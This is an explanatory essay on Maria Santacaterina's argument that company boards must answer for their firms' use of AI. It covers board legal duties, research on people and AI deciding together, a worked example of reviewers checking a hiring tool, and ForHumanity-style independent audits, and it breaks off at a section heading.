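# Maria Santacaterina's Case for Board Responsibility for AI

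## Maria Santacaterina's work and the duties of a company board

Maria Santacaterina is a UK-based adviser to company boards. She argues that boards and executives must answer for how their companies use artificial intelligence, and that technology should support human judgement without replacing it. She presents this to business readers as sound management as well as ethics.

Her subject is part of AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks that decide how people build or use AI and who answers for the results. Santacaterina writes for the boards and executives of ordinary companies, while much of the writing in the field concerns governments or the laboratories that build the largest models. A board of directors oversees a company, appoints its chief executive and answers for its conduct. Executives are the senior managers who run the company from day to day and report to the board.

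### Career and book

Santacaterina came to AI from the luxury industry. A conference biography, AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Maria Santacaterina*, says she worked in that industry for more than 25 years, at companies including the lingerie maker La Perla, the London department store Liberty and the wallpaper and fabric house Osborne & Little. The podcast The Only Constant says she has been a chief executive, senior executive and chief commercial officer. Neither account says which post she held at which company, or when.

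Her speaking agency tells the story a little differently. In Speakers Associates' *Maria Santacaterina*, the twenty-five years went on advising senior leaders through digital transformation, the reorganising of a business around new technology. The two versions may overlap, but the first names employers and is probably the better guide. It makes her a commercial executive who later turned adviser. She now runs her own consultancy and holds a master's degree in international relations. Most of the biographies call her a board adviser; only the podcast Love & Philosophy's *Remembering Human Resilience in the age of A.I. with Maria Santacaterina* bills her as a board director as well, without naming a board. (Publicity tends to round up. The trade magazine Computer Weekly put her on the longlist for its most influential women in UK technology, and The Only Constant turns this into a place among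 the winners.)

She is also a Fellow in ethics and risk at ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI systems. Speakers Associates tells clients that this role grounds her view of governance in "audit standards, not opinion". That overstates the role, since the biography on the non-profit's own site, ForHumanity's *Maria Santacaterina*, gives her title and business background but mentions no standard that she worked on. The fellowship shows where her sympathies lie and connects her to people who have thought hard about checking AI systems from outside, but it can't show that her own conclusions are right.

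Santacaterina's main publication is *Adaptive Resilience* (2023), a business book with nine chapters: Vision, Strategy, Culture, Growth, Innovation, Transformation, Governance, Sustainability and Evolution. The governance chapter (pp. 163–192) is the second longest, but it takes up only about an eighth of the chapters' total length. Wiley, the publisher, describes the book as a strategy guide for directors, chief executives and other business leaders, with case studies, and promises that it will help them "encourage visionary leadership and effective oversight". Oversight is therefore one theme in a book about remaking the company, which covers much besides governing AI.

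### What she has said in her own words

Little of Santacaterina's writing on the duties of boards is publicly available. Her longest freely available piece of prose seems to be the preface to her 384-page book, *Adaptive Resilience*, dated London, 6 February 2023, which the bookseller Schweitzer Online reproduces. Articles under her own name are hard to find, if she has published any. The book's governance chapter is not freely available, and the sales material reveals almost nothing of its argument. One bookseller lists "dynamic governance" among the book's keywords, but the term is vague. The free portion of Blinkist's *Adaptive Resilience Book Summary* deals with strategy. Elsewhere on the same page, Blinkist gives two different publication years for the book and treats it like a self-help title, recommending it for "mental toughness".

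Three long interviews fill some of the gap. The fullest is with Machine Learning Street Talk, a technical podcast, which released two and a half hours of conversation on 6 May 2024. Metacast's *Can Machines Replace Us?* (2024) lists sections of it on agency, hiring and ethics. Episode 28 of Love & Philosophy, hosted by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Andrea Hiott, spends about ten minutes on ethics, governance and the future of AI. In episode 7 of The Only Constant, Lasse Rindom talks to Santacaterina about weighing the opportunities of AI against its risks. All three recordings give her own words, but the written descriptions that accompany them are paraphrase, and some of the phrasing may be the host's. Her agency's profile is even further from her own words, because it is written to win bookings.

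Speakers Associates wrote the bluntest statement of the case against boards, that they have approved AI strategies they "cannot fully explain, govern, or defend". Santacaterina's preface is milder. She writes that chief executives and boards face growing pressure to solve society's hardest problems, and that new legislation will soon regulate AI further. She also writes that algorithms with unexplainable results can leave harm to individual citizens "unmitigated and residual risks undisclosed". She thinks people might have avoided the worst outcomes if they had first decided what was desirable, and she adds that being able to use technology for a task is no reason to use it.

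She doesn't say in the preface who should have reduced the harm or disclosed the risk. She probably means business leaders, since she is addressing them, and she agrees with the host on a "pressing need for strong governance", according to the description of the 2024 interview. But her whole case depends on the inference that because somebody should have dealt with the problem, the board must answer for it, and in the preface she leaves readers to make that inference themselves. She also invokes no legal doctrine there. She appeals to ethics, quoting several times from the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley's 1893 lecture on evolution and ethics.

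### Adaptive resilience, and the claim about profit

The book's central idea is adaptive resilience, Santacaterina's term for the capacity of people and companies to evolve under disruption, using technology without undermining human values and abilities. Resilience usually means returning to normal after a shock, but she asks for more. Suppose a retailer's suppliers fail and it installs forecasting software to keep its shelves full. It has recovered in the usual sense once the goods are back, but by Santacaterina's standard it would also matter whether its buyers have kept the skill to judge what to order when the forecast is badly wrong.

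Santacaterina describes adaptive resilience in different ways. In the preface, it is a capability that companies must build deliberately, to prepare for surprises and to secure both the success of the enterprise and "the survival of our species". On ForHumanity's site, it is a new approach to becoming "future-fit" that builds "enduring value and values". In the version that AI, Data & Analytics Network quotes, she goes further and makes the values a means to the value, saying that companies create lasting worth through respect for human beings and the environment. None of these descriptions includes a measure, so a board would have to invent its own test of whether its company had adaptive resilience, or had more of it than last year. The agency does advertise a talk that supplies "practical tests for the human-AI boundary in critical decision processes", so she may offer something more concrete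 in her talks.

The boldest part of the book's pitch is the link between values and money. A library catalogue dates Santacaterina's *Adaptive Resilience* to 2024, a year later than the publisher does, and includes an unsigned summary. According to the summary, a company that acts on values all people share does what is "optimal" for every side of its business, and higher profits are among the rewards. Wiley's blurb makes a softer promise of a "virtuous cycle of growth" that raises the bottom line while the company evolves.

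The word "optimal" in the catalogue summary implies that a company never earns more by acting worse. This is a stronger claim than the one many people would accept, that decent conduct often pays because customers come back and staff stay. If the stronger claim were true, a board's job would be fairly easy, since a director who cared only about profit would always vote the same way as one who cared about the people affected. If it is even occasionally false, boards will sometimes have to choose between profit and those people. In the preface, Santacaterina criticises "negative self-interest" and hopes for a "more positive growth trajectory", but this hope is about the world at large, and she offers no evidence there about the earnings of particular firms.

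### What a board does, and what it leaves to others

Directors do little of a company's work themselves, which helps explain what she is asking of them. Most are part-time. They meet at intervals, read papers that the executives have prepared, question the executives, and approve or refuse the largest decisions. *The Board Monitoring Function*, a paper on AI in large public companies, treats the board as a monitoring body and lists what scholars think hinders it: too little time, too little information, and the wrong mix of people.

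The *Directors Dialogue Digest* (2026), from the Philadelphia business school Drexel LeBow, draws on discussions in which directors compared their job to flying. A board normally cruises at 30,000 feet, but in a crisis or a big transformation it has to come down and look at detail. It is hard to do this without entering the "no-fly" zone where management runs things. AI makes the right height harder to judge because, by the directors' account, boards and managers are learning about it at the same time, whereas executives have usually handled a new factory or an acquisition before.

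Board Agenda's *How to avoid an AI failure* (2026) describes a company that buys an AI system to screen job applicants. The purchasing department likes the terms, and the decision looks sensible on paper. Six months later, people inside the company begin to worry that the system is filtering out candidates from certain backgrounds or regions, and then regulators, journalists and investors start asking about it too. In this case, the technology team can check whether the system runs reliably and how its scores differ between groups of applicants. The executives choose the supplier, decide how far recruiters may rely on the scores, and can switch the system off. The board's job is to decide whether the company should let software reject applicants at all, and to make sure that a named executive will report back if it goes wrong. The World Economic Forum made the same distinction in an earlier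 guide, *Empowering AI Leadership*, which discusses how boards should "oversee the leaders who make major decisions about AI".

Board Agenda expects outsiders to judge the board less on how it limits the damage than on why it thought the system was right. That is close to Santacaterina's position, and it seems fair where the board did approve the system. But in a large company, a purchase like this one could easily go through without a director hearing of it. *Algorithmic incompetence*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute, puts the share of organisations that use AI without the board's awareness at 86%. That figure comes from an advocate and is not one to rely on heavily. Even a much lower number would mean that boards sometimes fail by approving AI they don't understand and sometimes by never learning that the company has it.

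### Three legal ideas

Company law treats those two failures differently. Three terms used by lawyers and courts explain the difference, though Santacaterina uses none of them in her preface.

A *fiduciary duty* is a director's legal duty to act loyally for the company. If a director's sister owns the firm that sells the hiring tool, the director is disloyal to argue for buying it without disclosing the connection, even if the tool is excellent. In US usage, the term also includes the duty of care, which requires directors to prepare properly before deciding. A director who votes for the purchase without opening the papers has not done so. EqualAI (2026), a US non-profit, bases its playbook for boards on the premise that these duties already apply to AI.

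The *duty of oversight* requires directors to set up a way of learning about serious risks and to act on warnings. The directors of a bus company neglect this duty if they have no way of learning about failing brakes, or if they receive reports of failing brakes every month and do nothing. They don't have to inspect the brakes themselves. This duty is the most relevant one to the company whose managers bought AI without telling the board.

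Under the *business judgment rule*, US courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. Suppose the board of a supermarket chain studies the figures, debates the plan for an afternoon and opens twenty shops in a new region, and all of them lose money. A judge will not ask whether the plan was wise. The rule protects directors because of how they made the decision, so a board that approved the same plan in five minutes could lose that protection.

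For AI, most of the argument is over the word "informed". A guest on The Better Boards Podcast Series predicts that directors will soon be unable to call themselves well informed "without consulting an AI". This forecast of where the law is heading conflicts with Santacaterina's warnings about dependence, although the same episode also says that AI should challenge human insight, not replace it. *The Board Monitoring Function* concludes that individual directors stay responsible for the board's decisions even when AI helps with them. ECGI's *Are boards ready for AI?* includes a warning from the law professors Enriques and Zetzsche about the "tech nirvana fallacy", their term for the hope that technology will solve the old problems of corporate governance.

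Being informed is also a lower standard than the one Santacaterina's agency implies when it complains of strategies that boards cannot "fully explain". An airline's directors can buy engines without being able to explain the metallurgy of a turbine blade, because they rely on tests, maintenance records and people who do understand it. In *Is the challenge of governing AI any different to previous scenarios*, an essay on board oversight, Cargan (2024) argues that this arrangement fails with AI. He says boards have traditionally overseen processes, through reports that sound procedures are in place, but an AI system can be so opaque, even to its designers, that they will have to oversee outcomes instead. He calls that challenge unique, which is doubtful, since boards have long read accident rates and complaint figures. His practical advice still holds, though. The directors in the hiring case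 can ask how many qualified applicants the tool turned away last quarter, and from which regions, even if nobody at the company can explain how it ranks them.

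## Why she says human judgement must stay in charge

Santacaterina thinks people should keep making certain decisions themselves, even when software seems to make them competently, because of what she believes the software is. A director who judged the hiring tool purely by its results, as Cargan recommends, would therefore not satisfy her.

### From past data to human judgement

She makes this argument most clearly in her 2024 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, as summarised in Metacast's episode notes. She says AI systems often work from past data, so their answers may be out of date or wrong if the world has since changed. She also says AI has no consciousness, empathy or intuition, and that it processes data without understanding it, so it can't produce new meaning or ideas as people do. She concludes that AI may help a doctor, a judge or a manager but should not take the decision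 away from them. She calls attempts to automate or standardise complex human actions misguided and thinks they could dehumanise people.

Suppose a judge uses a program to estimate how often people with a certain criminal record reoffend. The defendant has that record, but she stopped drinking last year and now looks after her sick father, and nobody entered either fact in a database. The judge can hear this, imagine what prison would do to the household and give it some weight. Santacaterina would let the judge consult the program's figure, but she wouldn't let it determine the sentence.

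In the preface to her book, Santacaterina says that imagination distinguishes people from AI. People can learn from the past while "envisioning the future in the realm of the imagination". An anonymous summary of the book adds that people learn by sensing and acting in the world, whereas chatbots give only an illusion of understanding and cannot "ascribe moral values".

Santacaterina wrote in February 2023 that computational processes were "not yet general enough" to take in the nuances of natural language. That was debatable then and is very hard to defend now. Her claim about consciousness depends less on when she made it.

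Her argument also has a gap, because she has to say which decisions need empathy before AI's lack of it can be a reason to keep AI from making them. A thermostat has no consciousness, yet people accept its control of the heating. Health care and justice are plausible candidates, since a patient or a defendant has to live with the outcome. Business is much less plausible, because so much of it consists of managing stock levels and delivery routes. She does seem to accept the need for a distinction, since Speakers Associates promises her audiences a clearer view of where human judgement is the "binding constraint" on using AI and where it isn't.

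Many people share her conclusion for different reasons. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, interviewed in Poughia's (2025) *Conversations with Trailblazing Women*, wants AI to be part of the team in legal, medical and educational decisions, but wants humans to keep control because she considers AI unreliable and biased. A more reliable system would weaken Hall's reason, but it would not answer Santacaterina's objection that there is no conscious being inside the system.

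### Agency, categories and general intelligence

Santacaterina distinguishes agency from autonomy, two words that many people use interchangeably. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, offers one way to separate them. An AI system has agency when a person gives it a goal and some limits and it works out the means itself. For example, a passenger gives a driverless taxi an address, and the taxi chooses the route. Autonomy is how far the system acts without human control. The taxi needs a lot of autonomy because it must sometimes brake before it could consult a human. But people keep less control as its autonomy increases.

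She probably draws the line between autonomy and agency differently. In the interview she turned to agency right after discussing what life is, and she wants human agency kept at the forefront of technology. This suggests that she reserves agency for living beings with purposes of their own and thinks a machine can have autonomy at most. On that reading, the taxi is autonomous but lacks agency, because only the passenger has a purpose in making the trip.

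The distinction matters to a company on either definition. Suppose a bank tells its lending software to keep defaults as low as possible. The software will then determine how many honest but poor applicants the bank turns away, though nobody at the bank chose that number. The bank meant to delegate only the means, but it has also delegated part of the goal. Such worries are common among specialists. In *Human Resilience in the Age of AI*, a 2026 survey by Imagining the Digital Future, experts named the loss of human agency as their greatest concern.

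In two parts of the interview, one headed "Tyranny of Categorisation", Santacaterina objects to sorting people into categories. One reason, according to the summary of her book, is that people's thoughts, traits and bodies keep changing but the data about them don't. For example, someone who missed loan payments during a divorce six years ago may be a careful borrower today but still look like a bad risk on file.

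But a clerk with a paper form can pigeonhole people too. Data Smart Schools' *We need to talk about categories* (2021) describes a talk in which Charlton McIlwain, a scholar of race and technology, argued that "the categories precede the algorithm". Institutions were already sorting people by race, gender and ability, and new systems adopt those labels and strengthen their effects. In her preface, Santacaterina complains that algorithms reduce matters to "binary choices". That is not quite right, because many systems produce a score, which the company turns into a yes or no by choosing a cut-off. Her complaint applies better to the managers who choose the cut-off than to the software, which supports her wider case about who should be responsible for AI.

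She is also sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that could do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. She argues that forecasts of AGI neglect how complex and changeable human intelligence and consciousness are, and that machines cannot fully replicate either. She had respectable company in 2024. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told Koetsier, in *AGI*, that the notion was "kind of nonsense", because the definitions people give of intelligence are so simplistic. Her own preface is less settled. There she asks whether researchers should go on trying to build "Artificial super intelligence" if people might then be unable to stop it, which is a strange worry to have about something impossible. (She could reply that a machine might be dangerous without being intelligent in her sense.)

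Her scepticism shouldn't give boards much comfort. A system can take over the screening of job applicants without replicating a human mind, as long as it is cheap and does the job well enough.

### The claim that board responsibility needs

Santacaterina's premise conflates three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false: machines cannot do the task well, they cannot understand what they do, and nobody can hold them to account.

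Researchers can measure how well a machine does a task, but whether it understands the task is harder to test, partly because people mean different things by understanding. In *Prof. Melanie Mitchell 2.0*, another episode of Machine Learning Street Talk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that the concept is ill-defined and has many dimensions, so nobody can simply declare that a system has it or lacks it. Mitchell also warns against assuming that a machine that performs a human task must have human-like general intelligence.

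Accountability depends much less on what goes on inside the machine. Holding someone to account means demanding reasons from them and, if the reasons are bad, making them put things right or suffer a penalty. A company can switch off a hiring tool, but that doesn't help the applicants it wrongly rejected, and the tool can't compensate them or suffer a penalty.

The case for board responsibility needs only the claim about accountability. Even when a good recruiter does the job well and understands it, the board still answers for how the company hires. The directors would likewise remain responsible if somebody proved that the hiring tool was brilliant, or even conscious. ECGI's article on algorithmic incompetence illustrates the point with a pillow, which can support a head or suffocate someone, depending on who uses it. An AI agent, unlike a pillow, chooses its own means, but somebody decided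 to let it do so. An Australian court applied similar thinking to directors' own use of AI when it held, according to Neely (2026) in *AI in the boardroom*, that technology may assist comprehension but cannot displace judgment.

If nobody can hold the machine to account, some person has to answer for what it does, but that person could be the supplier, the recruiter who trusted the score or the executive who bought the system. Santacaterina needs a further argument to show that the board is responsible, and she won't find one in a theory of consciousness.

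Holding the board responsible for AI doesn't mean that a person must make the decisions. A railway company is responsible for its automatic signals, even though it doesn't post someone beside each one. So Santacaterina's rule that AI should aid people and not replace them needs a different argument, either that machines do the work badly or that they don't understand it.

### What AI has done since the interview

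The claim that machines do the work badly has become harder to defend since 2024. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. This conjecture, which Leslie Valiant posed in the late 1970s, concerns two ways of reducing a square grid of numbers to a single number. Both start by multiplying together sets of entries, with one entry from each row and column. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all.

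The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a fixed power of n. The AI systems proved that this is impossible for the permanent. In Anthropic's version, the number of operations grows at least as fast as n raised to a power that increases roughly in proportion to the cube root of log n. OpenAI's version has a fourth root instead, which makes it a slightly weaker result.

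This is hard to describe as reprocessing past data, unless that phrase also covers what mathematicians do. A result from the next day fits the description even less. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the number of steps needed to multiply two such grids, which grows like n to some power. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the power was 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4, whereas a system that could only repeat the opinions in its training data would have answered 2.

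So if a new idea is a correct and important one that nobody had before, Santacaterina was wrong to say that AI cannot produce any. She could reply, using her phrase about "intrinsic" meaning, that the theorem means nothing to the machine that proved it. That may be true, but it is a claim about what a machine understands, and it doesn't limit the work a machine can do.

The proofs leave the question of understanding open. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Shtetl-Optimized* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, called the main construction "alien craziness". The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the theorem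 was secure even though apparently no human understood the proof at the time. A program with no understanding can do that checking, so the certificate can't show whether the system that wrote the proof understood it. Accountability hardly arises either, because if a proof is wrong, mathematicians discard it and no patient or job applicant is worse off.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, since a computer can check the answers and they don't change from year to year. Ordinary paid work is a better guide for companies. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

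The claim that "machines can't do professional work" was nearly true of these projects in October 2025, but by November 2026 it was false for two in five of them. A board that bases its policy on what AI cannot do will have to keep rewriting the policy. But two other leading models score only about 21% in the same Anthropic table, so a company could buy a well-known product that does half as well.

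Freelance work also differs from hiring in that a client can inspect the finished job before accepting it, whereas nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done. The index measures the quality of the product. It doesn't show whether the agent understood the brief, or who should be responsible for the three projects in five that fall short.

### People and AI deciding together

Researchers can test "aid, not replacement" by comparing a person who has AI support with a person alone, and ideally with the AI alone too. The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening, reported by Gommers and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, an AI system scored the scans for risk and marked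 suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those at highest risk.

Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. That means nearly seven more cancers in every hundred were found at screening rather than after symptoms appeared or at a later appointment. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but that difference could be due to chance.

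This is strong evidence that AI can help experts with an important decision, and it supports Santacaterina in that a radiologist still read every scan. Other parts of the trial fit her view less well. The system sorted women into risk categories, which in this case benefited them. It also replaced the second radiologist on most scans while assisting the first, and earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in reading work. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the remaining radiologist added.

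Studies that do test the AI alone give her case less support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The result depended largely on which of them was better to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, because people overruled the AI when they should have accepted its answer. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

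Those experiments mostly predate modern chatbots, but the same problem has turned up since. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use the chatbot model GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, no real difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it. The researchers wrote its prompts, which tilts the comparison somewhat in its favour, but the doctors still gained almost nothing from access to a model that diagnosed the cases better than they did.

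This creates a difficulty for Santacaterina that grows as AI improves. If people add most where they are better than the machine, each advance leaves fewer decisions that keeping a person in charge improves. A hospital could find that its rule of human control leads to more deaths. It might still want a doctor in charge, so that patients have someone to question or so that somebody notices when the system fails in an unfamiliar way, but it would have to defend the rule on those grounds and acknowledge the additional deaths.

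Her agency describes human judgement as the asset "most easily eroded" by automation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that this may be happening. It studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, though, using AI as an aid is not a stable arrangement, because it can weaken the skill that made the human worth keeping. Adaptive resilience is meant to guard against this danger, which is a more practical reason for concern than anything about machine consciousness.

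Directors face the same question about their own work. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that boards already use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) reports that 49% of directors are reviewing which board decisions should stay human-led. Experiments like the one on hotel reviews will be of limited help to them. Answers in that experiment could be scored because each review was known to be fake or genuine. But when a board decides whether to buy a rival or close a factory, it never finds out what would have happened otherwise, so it can't easily compare its judgement with the AI's.

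## What boards would have to do about AI

According to Speakers Associates, boards that cannot explain, govern or defend their AI plans would also struggle, if questioned, to say how the systems might fail, what regulators might object to and what would happen to the people affected. The agency offers no evidence for this, but any company can check its own board by asking the directors.

According to the profile, boards should ask certain questions before approving an AI system, test where human decisions should begin in an important process, and use outside audit standards, including ForHumanity's. The profile lists all three as takeaways from Santacaterina's talks, but doesn't include any of the questions or tests. Metacast's notes on her 2024 interview show about three minutes on hiring, but no steps for a board to follow.

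A board acting on her advice would therefore need to get most of the details from other writers. The most useful source is the Institute of Directors' *AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025), a set of checklists from the UK's professional body for directors. It suits her aims because one goal it suggests is to add to human intelligence rather than replace it.

### One system, from proposal to shutdown

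Suppose the head of recruitment proposes a tool that scores job applicants and rejects the lowest scorers. She has to explain what problem it would solve and what else the company could do about it. The technologists test the tool on the company's past applications and report how often it goes wrong, for which groups, and what they could not test. The board decides whether software should do this job at all. The Institute of Directors would also have the board define in advance what would count as failure, which is much easier before the company has paid for the tool.

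When the proposal comes back, the board can approve or reject it. The Institute says it can also delay the tool or narrow its use, for instance by letting it rank applicants but not reject them. A test for where human decisions begin would help here, but Santacaterina hasn't published one. A board could start by asking how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone would notice it and how easily the company could reverse it. A wrong rejection is harmful, hard to notice and hard to reverse, because the applicant misses out on a job, rarely learns the reason and soon goes elsewhere. Once the board has decided, the executives negotiate the contract and set the cut-off score, and the technologists build the logs that record what the tool does.

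No board could do this for every piece of software that contains AI, so a large company would need a rule for which systems go to the board. Basing the rule on potential harm rather than price seems sensible, because a very cheap tool can reject thousands of people.

While the tool is in use, the executives run it, the technologists watch for errors, and the board mostly asks questions. Walker and Fallon Smith, writing in an accountants' magazine, suggest asking how many decisions the system makes each day, how many of them a person reviews, and what happens when the reviewers can't keep up. They would also ask when the company's measurements last showed a problem and how anyone found out. It would be worrying if the measurements had never shown one.

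At each periodic review, the technologists repeat the original tests, because the applicants or the jobs may have changed. A tool that worked well for choosing shop assistants may do badly when the company starts hiring drivers. The executives propose fixes for any problems, and the board decides whether its reasons for approving the tool still hold.

The board can't switch the tool off in an emergency, since it may not meet for weeks. Walker and Fallon Smith want one senior person to have that power. The board can decide beforehand what should trigger a shutdown and, afterwards, whether the tool may be used again. The technologists need to keep records good enough to identify the people the tool wrongly rejected, so that the executives can reconsider them.

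Naming a responsible person may not be enough, though. Smith (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, draws on a survey of 2,891 European leaders and argues that companies must build accountability into decision rights and how they judge performance. A manager who can switch off the hiring tool, but whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly, will probably leave it on.

### Four reviewers and 2,000 applications

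A board that asks about reviewers can learn what share of a tool's decisions they check. Suppose a company's tool screens 2,000 applications a day and four reviewers check its decisions. If each reviewer works six hours a day and spends five minutes on a case, each checks 72 applications. Together they check 288, or 14.4% of the total.

Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 60 people a day who met every requirement in the job advertisement. If the reviewers choose cases at random, on average they will see about 14.4% of these mistakes, or roughly nine a day, and the other 51 applicants will get no second look. Experiments on people working with AI suggest that the reviewers won't recognise all nine.

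The company could still tell its board that the tool operates under human oversight, the usual term for a person being able to understand, question, override or stop an AI system. Four people can override the tool, but they don't see most of what it does.

Each additional reviewer finds only about two more wrong rejections a day, so the company would need 14 reviewers to find half of them and 28 to find them all.

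Targeted checks find more mistakes if the company knows where mistakes are likely. Suppose 400 of the rejected applicants only just missed the cut-off, and 40 of the 60 mistakes are among them. If four reviewers read 288 of these applications, they would find about 29 mistakes, more than three times as many as before, at no extra cost.

But the tool's mistakes may be mostly among the lowest scores, for example if it marks down people who spent years away from work raising children. If only 10 of the 60 mistakes were near the cut-off, targeted checks would find about seven, fewer than random checks would, and the company wouldn't know because nobody would be reading the low-scoring applications. To guard against this, the company could keep one reviewer on random checks while the other three read the near misses. In the favourable case, the four reviewers would then find about 23 mistakes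 instead of 29, but over a month the random checks would give the company a fair estimate of how many mistakes the tool makes and which applicants they affect.

The company could also let the tool reject fewer people. If a person had to decide on all 400 near misses, the work would take about 33 hours a day and require six reviewers. They would rescue 40 of the 60 applicants, 11 more than four reviewers would with targeted checks. If the two extra reviewers did random checks instead, they would rescue only about four.

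Letting the tool reject fewer people looks like the best option if the company can afford the two extra reviewers and someone also checks a sample of the low scorers. Six reviewers have time to check 32 of them a day. Before choosing this option, the board should ask how many good applicants the recruiters rejected when they read every application themselves. If it was 100 a day, the tool is an improvement even with its 60 mistakes. The executives can work out the staffing, but the board has to decide how many wrong rejections the company will accept and how much it will pay to avoid the rest.

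### Who can judge the tool?

There are two arguments against relying on the technology team to supply the number 60. The Corporate Governance Institute's *AI*, an article for directors, describes leaving oversight to the IT department alone as "abdication", since AI also affects a company's legal position, workforce and investors. ForHumanity's founder, Ryan Carrier, makes a stronger argument in *The Rise of the Ethics Committee* (2021), which says that design teams have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own work. A team that has spent a year on a hiring tool, for example, has a reason to undercount its mistakes.

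This objection is weaker when the company bought the tool from a supplier, though its technology team may have recommended that supplier. The objection also applies to people other than Carrier's engineers, since a board that approved the tool would also like to hear that it works.

The usual objection is that directors know too little about AI to make these judgements. Walker and Fallon Smith cite a Deloitte study in which 66% of directors had "limited to no knowledge" of AI, and a 2025 Gartner survey in which 80% of non-executive directors thought their board's practices were inadequate for overseeing AI. In an Institute of Directors survey of nearly 700 directors and business leaders, half said their organisation used AI, and a quarter were concerned that it lacked an AI policy, strategy or data governance framework.

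Boards seem to be paying more attention to AI. NACD's *Director Essentials*, a guide from the US directors' association, reports that in 2023 only 28% of directors called AI a regular feature of board conversations. AI CERTs, a certification vendor, cites a newer NACD finding that 62% of boards had AI on their formal agendas, but says only 36% had adopted a framework for governing it. It also cites the governance software company Diligent, which found that just 3% had fully integrated AI into their oversight of risk. The figures are all imprecise, because the 28% and 62% come from different questions and much of this research comes from organisations that sell help to boards. Still, they suggest that many boards discuss AI without having worked out how to oversee it.

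The people who run AI often don't fully understand it either, so handing the job back to the technologists wouldn't solve this. Walker and Fallon Smith report a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 46% of UK financial firms only partly understood the AI they used. Directors can follow the arithmetic of the hiring example, but they can't tell whether the true number of wrong rejections is 60 or 200. To find out, they need someone who understands the tool and had no part in choosing it.

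### How a ForHumanity audit works

In an independent AI audit, someone outside the company checks an AI system and its management against set criteria. ForHumanity trains auditors, but separate firms carry out the audits. Volunteers do much of the writing of its criteria. According to ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, anyone may join and comment on the criteria word by word, and ForHumanity decides which suggestions to adopt. It also seeks approval from governments willing to give it.

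The auditor can only pass or fail a company on each rule. Rules that use "shall" are compulsory. A company can decline a rule that uses "should" if it records the risk and its reason for accepting that risk. If a rule uses "may", the company must document its choice and the pros and cons.

Hiring tools have their own rules. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026), a draft for the European Union, covers 14 uses of AI in employment, and software that ranks CVs falls under recruiting and hiring. To obtain the hiring certificate, a company must also pass a broader audit of how it governs AI.

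As part of that governance, ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) requires a committee for algorithmic risk, which deals with matters such as bias and security, and another for ethics. A smaller company may give a committee's duties to a named officer, but the auditor's report must then note the added risk.

The ethics committee handles choices that have no purely technical answer. In Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, Carrier gives the example of how far a model may drift from its original purpose before the company has to act. In the hiring example, the committee might consider whether missing 51 people a day is acceptable.

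Carrier thinks such a committee should advise and leave the decision to the company. He criticises the members of Axon's ethics board who resigned after the chief executive proposed putting the company's Tasers on drones. In his view, they should have explained what the change would mean for staff and customers and, if they couldn't accept the outcome, left quietly. The Institute of Directors wants its equivalent committee to have formal authority to pause or veto projects. That seems safer, because a committee that can only advise in confidence could easily become "window dressing", which is how Carrier himself described most ethics committees in 2021.

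The auditor examines contracts, correspondence, logs, procedure manuals and public disclosures, and can also run technical tests. A company can show how it reached a decision by producing minutes of the debate and a record of the risk it accepted. Directors don't have to manage compliance day to day, but under the manual, top management, including the board, is accountable for systemic failures. A certificate lasts 12 months, and the auditor can withdraw it sooner, for instance if the company stops monitoring the system.

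The audited company pays the auditor. The auditor in turn pays ForHumanity a licence fee for using its criteria.

### Independence and box-ticking

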